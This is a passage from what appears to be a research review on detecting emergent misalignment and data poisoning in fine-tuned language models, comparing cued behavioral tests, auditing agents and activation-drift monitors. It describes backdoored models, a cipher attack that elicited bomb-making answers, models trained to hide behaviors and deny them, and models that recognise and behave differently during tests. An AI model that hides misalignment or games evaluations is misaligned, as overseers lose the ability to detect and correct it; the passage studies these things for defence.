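For GPT-4o, the cue mattered far more than the mix. Raising the mix from 20% to 90% added less than three points. Misalignment still appeared at 5%. In their own code series, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature rise at that same 5%, but their behavioral test found nothing until 75%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different mixtures and tests, but it suggests that a large part of the gap between 5% and 75% could have come from the test questions.

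Other coding cues worked too. Embedding the question in a web application's code was among the most effective, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer had a smaller effect. The researchers also found the pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, with insecure code and bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer as if to a complete beginner.

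More bad data did not always make a question more revealing. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, no matter the cost, the share of misaligned answers under the Python prompt peaked at an intermediate proportion of bad data and then fell. To rule out noise, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at 20%, 50% and 90% bad data, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. Anyone who chooses test questions by trying them on heavily poisoned models might therefore discard a question that works best on models trained with less bad data.

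Corrective training seems to hide the problem without quite removing it, though the result is far weaker than the one for mixed data. The researchers took GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers to the plain questions fell almost to zero. With the Python prompt, the rate was ten times as high but still only 0.41%, or about ten answers out of some 2,400. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

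A similar test overturned a reassuring control result from the original work on emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes had seemed aligned on the standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues added a note to the questions about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same note.

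They suggest that these results arise because a model can fit bad training examples in two ways. It can learn to behave badly in general, or only when the prompt has certain features, such as a code template. Harmless chat in the same dataset counteracts the general change but does little to undo the conditional one. The misbehavior triggered by a cue is still broad, and includes harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to the training data.

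### Who can write the cues

A developer who holds the training data can look up the cues in it. They could sort the examples by topic, format and system prompt, write a wrapper that imitates each group, and ask the same questions with and without each wrapper. They should also put the wrapped questions to the reference run, since a wrapper might make any model's answers worse. They would not need to know in advance which group was harmful. For a dataset that mixes code with chat, one coding wrapper might be enough.

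The test requires more answers as the data becomes more varied. With 20 groups, eight questions and 100 answers to each, it takes 16,000 answers per model. If each of the 20 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model will trigger one false alarm on average, so the developer also needs a stricter threshold for each comparison.

Access to the fine-tuning data helps testers less when the feature that marks the bad examples looks unimportant. The trigger in Bowen and colleagues' backdoor was the year given in the prompt, and a tester who sorted the prompts by topic and format might never vary the year. Prompt cues also help less when harmful and correct answers respond to the same kind of question, as in Kaplan's medical dose series. No feature of those prompts separates the good examples from the bad, so the model has no obvious context to confine its misbehavior to.

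An outside auditor without the training data has to guess which cues trigger the bad behavior, and some are very hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction to the training examples that explains the bad behavior away, so that the model won't generalize from it. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, among 3,000 harmless examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never identified as Hitler, even when the question used the distinctive format of the 90 examples. With both the format and the original instruction, they identified as Hitler nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when the instruction told them never to adopt an unexpected character, which few auditors would think to try.

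### How many answers a test needs

Even a tester with good questions can collect too few answers. If n independent answers contain no harmful one, the highest true rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If all 30 answers in a test are clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad answers is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. With 800 clean answers the bound is 0.37%, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

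Parekh's test used 30 prompts and required at least two harmful answers to count as a signal. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time would pass about 55% of the time, so the test could easily have missed contamination that a few hundred prompts would have exposed.

Comparing two models takes more answers still. For a test that catches a real difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed from each model is roughly

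n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For Kaplan's example of a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%, the terms in square brackets are 0.003984 and 0.008919, which sum to 0.012903, and the squared difference is 0.000025. The required sample is 7.84 × 0.012903 / 0.000025, or about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Published rates for open models are often below 1%, so many tests that reported a change, and many that reported none, could not reliably tell the two apart.

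By the same formula, distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from the 22.3% that GPT-4o reached with the Python prompt takes only a few dozen answers per model. Finding the right context therefore helps a tester far more than collecting more answers to the wrong questions.

The replies also have to be independent, and a hundred answers to one question are not. If a fine-tuned model happens to react badly to the question about ruling the world, many of its answers to that question will be bad together. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

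1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so the 800 answers carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. Kaplan puts it more starkly and counts only eight independent units in the standard eight-question test. That is right if the tester wants to know how the model behaves on questions in general. If the tester only wants to know whether the answers to those eight questions have changed, the repeated answers do count.

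Kaplan's remedy is to write more questions. The test for self-interested behavior has 30 questions in six wordings each, and the smallest change it could detect was roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. For a set of 35 harmful requests with one wording each, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help little, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Switching off a model's step-by-step reasoning can also reveal a change that the test misses at the default setting.

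### Agents that audit fine-tuned models

Writing cues by hand is slow, so several teams have given the job to AI agents. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent reads the fine-tuning data, works out how an attacker would use the finished model, and then tries using the model that way. One of their attacks taught a model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, though the model seemed safe in plain English. The agent learned the cipher from three training examples, asked in cipher how to make a bomb, and decoded the answer.

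They tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times. Their results with different sets of tools show how much the training data adds. When the agent could only question the models, it caught 1.4% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With only a fixed benchmark of 330 harmful requests it caught 19.4%, and with only the training data, 23.1%. When it could read the data, question the models and adapt the benchmark to the suspected attack, it caught 47.7%. With the full set of tools, it caught the 56.2% they report as their best result.

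One attack mixed harmful examples into an otherwise harmless dataset, where they made up 1% of the data. The agent usually missed them when it looked at examples one at a time, but succeeded once other models had summarized the whole dataset for it. It did worst on a model trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model. These sequences contain nothing a reader would recognize as harmful.

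The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. If the threshold is strict enough to remove that false alarm, the agent with all its tools catches only 6.2% of the attacks. The version without data summaries or Python catches 45.3% with no false alarms. Some alarms on harmless models also had a basis, because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals.

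An auditor without the data does less well. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it when asked. An agent investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings of texts for the target model to continue outside the chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

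Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on the models trained most strongly against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. In one case, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI regulation and raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but two tools that used only the model's output reached 15.

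This supports behavioral tests only to a limited extent. The agents examined only the fine-tuned model's activations, whereas the drift monitors compare those with the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent given activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training data more accurately than prompting did. Their main test also included no clean models. The agents knew something was hidden and had ten guesses, while a developer must decide whether anything is wrong at all.

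Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, did include clean models, and they used doses as low as those in the CANARY experiments. Their method is a fixed procedure and involves no agent. It looks for poison tied to a task, such as a model that works a chosen name or sentence into its answers whenever a user asks for a short poem. It needs the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models and a list of candidate tasks:

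1. For each of 141 tasks, the original model starts an answer to some prompts. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor measures how far their probabilities for each next token differ. The five most likely tokens at each position are enough. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the next step.
2. Both models answer prompts from those three tasks. The auditor raises the alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers to a task and in none of the original model's.

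The main experiment used 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 1,000 harmless examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the data). The method named the right task for 56 of them. It did much better on the 53 attacks that had worked, naming the right task for 45. An attack counted as having worked if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

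The first step resembles the logit KL measure that Parekh did not report for whole models at a 1% dose. At that dose, Sun and colleagues found the poisoned task among the top three for 18 of 36 models, compared with 30 of 36 at 4.8%. Poison at 1% can therefore leave a visible trace in a model's output probabilities, at least for this kind of attack. Sun and colleagues also tried using differences in hidden states and attention instead, but these located the task no better.

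The method depends on having the target task in its list of candidates. When the researchers removed that task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Running the more thorough second step on all 141 tasks does not solve this, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. The method also searches for repeated wording, so it would probably miss subtly bad medical advice that is phrased differently each time.

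| Audit | What the auditor could use | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues | Fixed benchmark only | 19.4% of audits | 1% |
| Egler and colleagues | Training data, both models, all tools | 56.2% of audits | 1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat with the fine-tuned model | 35.5% of runs | not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the best output-based tool | 58.0% of runs | not measured |
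| Sun and colleagues | Output probabilities and answers of both models | 56 of 108 models | 1 of 30 models |

The attacks differ too much to rank these audits against each other, but even the audit with the highest detection rate missed more than 40% of the bad models or runs.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Supporters of internal monitoring reply that a cued test works only if someone guesses the context, while the toxic persona feature rose on ordinary questions with no cue. That is a real advantage if it holds up, but how far it extends is uncertain. Dubiński and colleagues did not read activations, so their experiments do not show whether a model that misbehaves only in a coding context has different activations when it answers a plain question. A monitor that reads activations on neutral prompts might also need the cue.

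Their other objection is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best, so later releases may well do better still. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier trained on activations also separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

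A model that can recognize a test may not act differently because of it. Li and colleagues measured only how well models recognize tests when asked directly, and they treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted. Kaplan looked for an effect on behavior. Two judge models rated the questions in Kaplan's tests 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, but the most test-like questions on self-interest showed no less drift than the others. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested.

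So test recognition is a weak objection when the corruption is accidental, since nothing in the training data rewards the model for hiding it. But an attacker can supply that reward. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, and had to adjust its activations to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. Kaplan names activation readings and test questions drawn unpredictably from real use as defenses against a model that hides its drift on purpose, but tests neither against such a model. A developer with a log of real requests could at least try drawing such questions from it. Those requests may also contain cues that nobody thought to write into a test, because they come from the setting where the model will work.

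## Does the internal signal come earlier in a training run?

After finding the toxic persona feature, OpenAI wrote of "a path towards an early warning system for misalignment during model training". Such a system needs a signal that appears early in training, not just at a low dose of poisoned data. Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland measured activations and tested behavior at the same checkpoints. Their monitor identified dangerous checkpoints very reliably, but in most runs it did so no earlier than the behavioral test.

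### Trait-space monitoring

The monitor tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, the researchers measured drift along each trait direction on their 115 neutral prompts. They divided the results by the length of the original average activation, because activations are about 80 times larger in some models than in others. This gave each checkpoint a drift vector of seven numbers.

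They also tested each checkpoint's behavior by collecting one answer to each of 72 questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned.

They trained a random forest for each model to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers in the drift vector. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. An alarm goes off when the predicted rate is above 6%.

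The researchers used four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples at a time. They trained the random forests on 48 runs that used insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, or a mostly harmless set in which the assistant complied with a few harmful requests. They then tested the forests on 36 runs with three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints in those runs, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989.

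The same procedure worked less well with other inputs. For most of these inputs, the table shows the version that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Drift along one "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Drift along the seven main directions of change in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
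| Total size of the drift, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Training loss, which developers log anyway, is close to useless here. The total size of the drift has a 24% miss rate, but many of those misses are due to where the alarm threshold falls. Its AUROC is 0.959, so it ranks checkpoints by danger nearly as well as the seven traits do.

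The choice of traits also matters. With seven harmless traits, such as formality, humor and creativity, in place of the original seven, the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints. With seven random directions, it missed 43.9%. Using just three of the original traits (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) gave the same number of errors as using all seven, and the monitor missed only 2.8% with honesty alone.

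The low error rates depend on the random forest's training data. When the researchers left out bad medical advice and then tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. Risky financial advice and subtle misinformation are both forms of bad advice, so the main test was easier than its "held-out" label implies. The training data doesn't have to cover the same subject, though. A monitor trained on no bad advice, but on runs with stories endorsing reckless sports, missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports runs, it missed 68%. The monitor seems to need examples of dangerous checkpoints, which a company would have to produce by deliberately corrupting its own model.

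### When the alarm goes off

The model became dangerous in 24 of the 36 test runs. In four of these runs, the alarm went off before the measured rate crossed 6%. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a way to screen checkpoints that takes little compute, and do not claim it gives consistent advance warning.

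The error counts for each model and dataset show a pattern in the few early and late alarms. All three Llama runs on risky financial advice set off the alarm ten steps early, and one Qwen run on the same data set it off 20 steps early. All three Gemma runs on subtle misinformation set it off ten steps late, as did another Qwen run on risky financial advice. If activations simply changed before behavior, early alarms would probably be more widespread. It seems more likely that the random forest predicts slightly too high a rate for Llama on one dataset and slightly too low a rate for Gemma on another.

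However, the monitor was trained to predict the current misalignment rate, which would hide any lead the internal signal had. Suppose a model's drift is 1, 2 and 3 units at steps 10, 20 and 30, and its misalignment rate at those steps is 0%, 2% and 9%. The activations have already moved at step 10, when the answers still look normal. But a regressor trained on this run learns to match a drift of 1 with a rate of 0%, a drift of 2 with 2%, and a drift of 3 with 9%, so it will raise the alarm at step 30, exactly when the behavioral test does. A perfect predictor of the current rate would have a lead of zero in every run, and the scoring counts any earlier alarm as an error. All five false alarms in the main test occurred in runs that later became dangerous.

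The result is therefore evidence against using this monitor as an advance warning, but it doesn't establish that activations and behavior change at the same time. A direct test would train the regressor to predict the misalignment rate 20 or 30 steps later and compare its predictions with a forecast based on the behavioral scores up to that point. That forecast would preferably use the judge's average scores, not just the share of answers below the cutoff.

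The measurements are also taken only every ten steps, so a lead of five steps will often look like no lead. The behavioral label is noisy too, because it is based on at most 72 answers. A checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 8% will score at or below the 6% line about 31% of the time. A short lead or lag in a single run could therefore easily be chance.

The monitor can still give an earlier warning because it takes less compute and can therefore run more often. It needs one pass over 115 prompts, while the behavioral test has to generate up to 72 answers and send each one to a judge model twice. Suppose a company has enough compute to run the behavioral test every 100 steps and the monitor every 10. If the model becomes dangerous at a random point, the company will learn of it after 50 steps on average from the test and after 5 from the monitor, a gain of 45 steps even if activations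 and behavior change at the same moment. That advantage shrinks if a smaller behavioral test is good enough, because the company can run it more often.

### Harmless training also moves the activations

A monitor that reacts to any large change would stop many good runs. In the calibration runs, 78.6% of the variation in the drift vectors lay along a single axis, on which harmlessness and helpfulness fall and power-seeking rises. Harmless mathematics training moved Llama and Gemma in almost the same direction as bad medical advice did, though less far, so movement along this axis does not by itself show that a model is becoming harmful.

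Distance along the axis doesn't reliably show how often a model will give misaligned answers either. Two Llama runs, one trained on insecure code and the other on subtle misinformation, ended at almost the same point on the axis. The first model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, which is why the monitor uses all seven numbers.

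Nghiem and colleagues tested this with a matched experiment. They took stories that endorsed reckless behavior in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious version for each prompt. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on the reckless stories and, separately, on the safe ones, with three random seeds. Both sets of runs used the same prompts and settings, so only the stories differed.

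Models trained on reckless stories ended with misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while those trained on safe stories stayed below 0.5%. Yet the safe stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The monitor still mostly distinguished between the two groups. For Llama, the misalignment rate it predicted after the safe stories was only 21% of its prediction after the reckless ones. Across all 312 checkpoints, it missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones.

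The sports experiment is better evidence than the main test that the monitor detects more than general drift, because all 12 safe runs in the main test used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models. The monitor did worst on Qwen, where it missed 4 of the 8 dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints, four in Qwen and two in Llama, had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.4%, so the monitor is least reliable near the danger threshold, where an early warning would have to come.

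### When the training setup changes

Results from reusing a finished monitor on a different kind of run ranged from good to complete failure. The table shows results for the random-forest version, first as calibrated on the original runs and then after an adjustment.

| Change | Missed, as calibrated | False alarms, as calibrated | Missed, after adjustment | False alarms, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
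| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4, a 14B model | 0% | 7.4% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B version | 100% | 0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Start from a misaligned model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93), but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% helped, but the researchers chose that threshold using the test results, so a company couldn't count on finding it in advance. Full fine-tuning also leaves less time for any warning. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but reached its full size within ten steps with full fine-tuning. The first reading came at step 10, too late to catch the drift partway. The answers also changed quickly, and 382 of the 468 checkpoints were dangerous.

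For the two larger models, the researchers first used a monitor trained on the four smaller ones. It worked on Phi-4, which comes from a different family. But it missed every dangerous checkpoint of the 14B Qwen model, even though its training had included a 7B Qwen model. The researchers then trained a new monitor for each larger model on that model's own runs.

The monitor also failed when the model was misaligned before the run began, probably because it measures movement away from the starting point, and a model that starts out bad and stays bad barely drifts. After retraining, it flagged every checkpoint, good or bad. The researchers got a tolerable balance only by moving the danger line to about 22%, where it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 10%. A company that fine-tunes a model that someone else has already fine-tuned should therefore test that model's behavior before relying on drift.

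For longer runs, the researchers built a different alarm. They fine-tuned models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples of either risky financial advice or Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the Alpaca checkpoints, since harmless drift also accumulates. They added the step number and the average drift per step as inputs, and included a long harmless run in the calibration data. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint, with no false alarms in three models and a 2.8% false alarm rate in Gemma. But its accuracy is sensitive to the threshold, which is set at a 50% estimated probability of danger. At 60% it would miss 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 40% it would flag 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

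Even rewording the instructions that define the traits can worsen the calibration. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased them, the AUROC barely changed, but the miss rate at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

### A reading at the first step

The earliest possible warning would come from the first update to the model's weights. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this warning in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The paper uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect some quantity, rather than reading activations directly.

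It starts with a set of questions unrelated to the training data. Each question comes with a misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The margin M measures how much more probable the model finds the misaligned one:

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

Fine-tuning tries to reduce the loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. With Adam, the training algorithm in these experiments, the first step moves every weight by nearly the same amount, up or down, whichever reduces the loss. The direction of the step is u = −sign(∇L), and its effect on the margin is

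R = ∇M · u

where ∇L and ∇M are the gradients of the loss and the margin. For example, take a model with three weights and a loss gradient of (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). The first step is (−1, 1, −1). If the margin gradient is (−0.3, 0.4, 0.2), then R = 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.5. R is positive, so this step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one. To compare datasets, Nadaf divides R by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

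Nadaf compared the insecure code of the original experiments with the same code requested for teaching purposes. The first step on the plain insecure code leaned further toward misaligned answers in 69% of the 75 groups of questions. So the first update already reflects what the examples imply about the writer's intentions. The difference was only about 7% of the lean that the two datasets had in common, however, and other data leaned further than either:

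| Data used for the first step | Average cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Insecure code for teaching purposes | 0.0179 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

Given these figures, a simple cutoff at step one would not work, because any cutoff low enough to flag the insecure code would also flag harmless chat. The insecure-code set also contained only bad examples, and the lean due to intent would presumably be smaller in a set that mixed bad examples with good ones.

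Comparing two versions of the same dataset is more promising. Adding an instruction that makes the bad behavior unsurprising reduced the lean about ten times as much as adding scrambled text of the same length. A developer could in principle compare a supplier's answers with trusted answers to the same prompts. But the two sets would differ in style and length, and judging by the table, differences unrelated to intent can easily outweigh a 7% effect.

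Nadaf also found that the first training step predicts which groups of questions will change most later. The effect on each group at step one had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the group's margin had moved at later checkpoints, up to step 375. This prediction does not distinguish good data from bad, because the first step on one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well as the changes caused by its own. A tester could use it to pick the questions most likely to reveal a change.

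An alarm based on the first training step would have wrongly ranked the insecure code as worse than the teaching version. After 375 steps, models trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the teaching version. The teaching version is not a perfectly clean control, since Dubiński and colleagues found that it can cause misalignment that appears only with a cue.

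With insecure code, the margin had risen by 37.4 units at step 20 and by 39.5 at step 375, so about 95% of the rise came in the first 20 steps. It rose almost as much with the teaching version. The margin depends only on the model's output probabilities, so someone who can see those probabilities can track it without reading activations.

In a separate experiment, Nadaf did study activations and found that, before any fine-tuning, the model already had a small set of directions that separated reckless speakers from careful ones. When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad data, the misalignment rate was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention. The model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may simply have stopped it from playing a bad character at all. The result is a reason to watch these directions from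 the start of a run, but Nadaf did not track them from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether they move before the answers change.

### Other early signs

Researchers have also looked for a warning in the weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) write in *An Emergent Mirage* that earlier work by Turner and colleagues found the added LoRA weights changing direction sharply as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues looked for this turn in a 14B Qwen model that they trained alternately on bad and good financial advice. They saw a sharp turn near step 200 of the first bad phase, but it did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate and did not recur in later phases. The weights swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. Nadaf objects that Rao and colleagues give no baseline for how much the weights would swing by chance. Still, the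 Maryland results also suggest that weights are a poor guide, since a monitor that used only the overall size of the LoRA update missed half the dangerous checkpoints.

Some behavior changes early as well. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tested a 7B Qwen model every two steps as it trained on medical or mathematical data with varying amounts of error. With the bad medical data, the model began making things up from step 2 and giving malicious answers at steps 14 to 16, a gap of 12 to 14 steps, or six or seven checkpoints. The paper's abstract gives a lead of about 18 to 22 checkpoints, which can't be the gap between these two onsets if malicious answers had begun by step 16.

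When trained on bad mathematics data, the model also made things up but hardly ever became malicious. Fabrication would therefore be a false alarm for malice, though few developers would want to keep such a model. The medical result sets a harder standard for internal monitors. A monitor that goes off a few steps before the first malicious answers may still detect the problem later than a simple test for false statements, because that test measures something closer to what the bad data trains the model to do.

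How useful an earlier warning is depends on what the developer can do without it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned models on insecure code for 40 steps and tested their behavior every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, the researchers could return to a checkpoint with at least 90% of the task performance and no measured misalignment. If an internal alarm and a behavioral test go off together, a developer who saves checkpoints can also return to the last one that passed the test, losing only the training steps since then. That checkpoint may still have misalignment that the test missed.

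## Does the internal signal appear at lower doses?

When a model trained on a little bad data passes a behavioral test, either the data hardly changed it or the test missed the change. Telling these apart requires measuring both the activations and the answers of the same models. Kaplan did this in October 2026 with models trained on doses of bad data from 1% to 100%. One model's activations shifted at doses where its answers looked normal. But when Kaplan switched off that model's step-by-step reasoning, its answers shifted at about the same doses as its activations.

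### How Kaplan measured drift

Kaplan used two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot. Kaplan trained Qwen at ten doses between 1% and 100%, and Llama at 75%, 90% and 100%. Each model also had a reference run at 0%. Every run used the same 6,000 medical questions, LoRA settings and amount of training, and each larger dose included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones.

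The main behavioral test asked whether a model would turn down resources, access or autonomy that its task did not require. A judge model labeled each answer, and the drift is a difference in percentage points:

drift = aligned share at the given dose − aligned share at 0%

Kaplan also ran a null test in which every model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. Over 40 combinations of model and settings, the 95% interval for self-interest excluded zero twice, as expected by chance alone.

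For each comparison, Kaplan calculated the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change the test would catch 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was 3.2 points for Qwen at a 75% dose with reasoning on, but 8.0 points at a 25% dose with reasoning off. Failing to detect drift is therefore much weaker evidence that drift is absent in the second case.

For the internal readings, Kaplan ran the code of Nghiem and colleagues on the same models, with their seven traits and 115 neutral prompts. The readings come from one intermediate layer, which Kaplan chose in advance, with reasoning off. Kaplan expresses each as a percentage of the full shift, where s is the projection onto the trait direction:

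reading = 100 × [s(dose) − s(0%)] / [s(100%) − s(0%)]

For power-seeking, the full shift was 43.1 thousandths of the length of the original model's typical activation. At a 25% dose, the shift was 8.8 thousandths, or 20% of the full shift.

### Reasoning hides most of the drift

| Dose | Self-interest drift, Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest drift, Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest drift, Llama | Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning off |
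|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 5% | −0.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 7.5% | 0.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 51% |
| 95% | −9.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| 99% | −13.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
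| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers did not change detectably at any dose up to 75%. The first clear change came at 90%. With reasoning off, the model trained at the 75% dose gave aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the reference run. On the medical questions, it gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with reasoning on.

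A second judge graded the answers from 1 to 7 and found a change of only −0.02 at the 75% dose. A judge's cutoff can hide small changes in other studies, but it does not explain the missing drift here. However, the second judge had little room to find a change, since 97% of the reference run's answers already got a 7.

Kaplan tested how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift by cutting the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer. At a 75% dose, drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with 256 tokens, which was usually too few for the model to finish reasoning. At a 100% dose, 256 tokens reduced drift by about half. Longer reasoning reduced it little further at either dose.

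The model did not seem to be hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers, since the two appeared together in less than 2% of replies. The opposite was more common at a 100% dose, where 22 of 335 replies had aligned reasoning followed by a misaligned answer.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning gives the original safety training more influence over the answer. Kaplan tried to separate these explanations by replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence. At a 75% dose, drift was 23 points with nothing before the answer, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, but the benefit of filler is uncertain because it was distinguishable from zero in only one of four comparisons.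 Training on the same answers with reasoning included would test the first explanation more directly.

The jump at 90% also depends on single runs at 90%, 95% and 99%, and on how Kaplan handled long replies. When the model ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In the experiment that instead cut the reasoning off and kept the answer, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at the 75% dose, even with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

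In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), models tended to be less safe in slow-thinking mode than in fast mode on ordinary harmful requests. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern under an attack that wrote the start of its reply, complying 35.2% of the time in fast mode and never in slow mode. Testers should therefore test both modes, since either may show the worse behavior.

### The internal readings compared with the right answers

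Kaplan took the internal readings before the model had written anything, with reasoning off, so the fair behavioral comparison is with the answers the model gives without reasoning. The table shows both as a percentage of the change at a 100% dose.

| Dose | Power-seeking | Honesty | Harmlessness | Corrigibility | Confidence | Self-interest answers | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
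| 7.5% | −1% | 0% | 23% | −1% | −6% | not tested | not tested |
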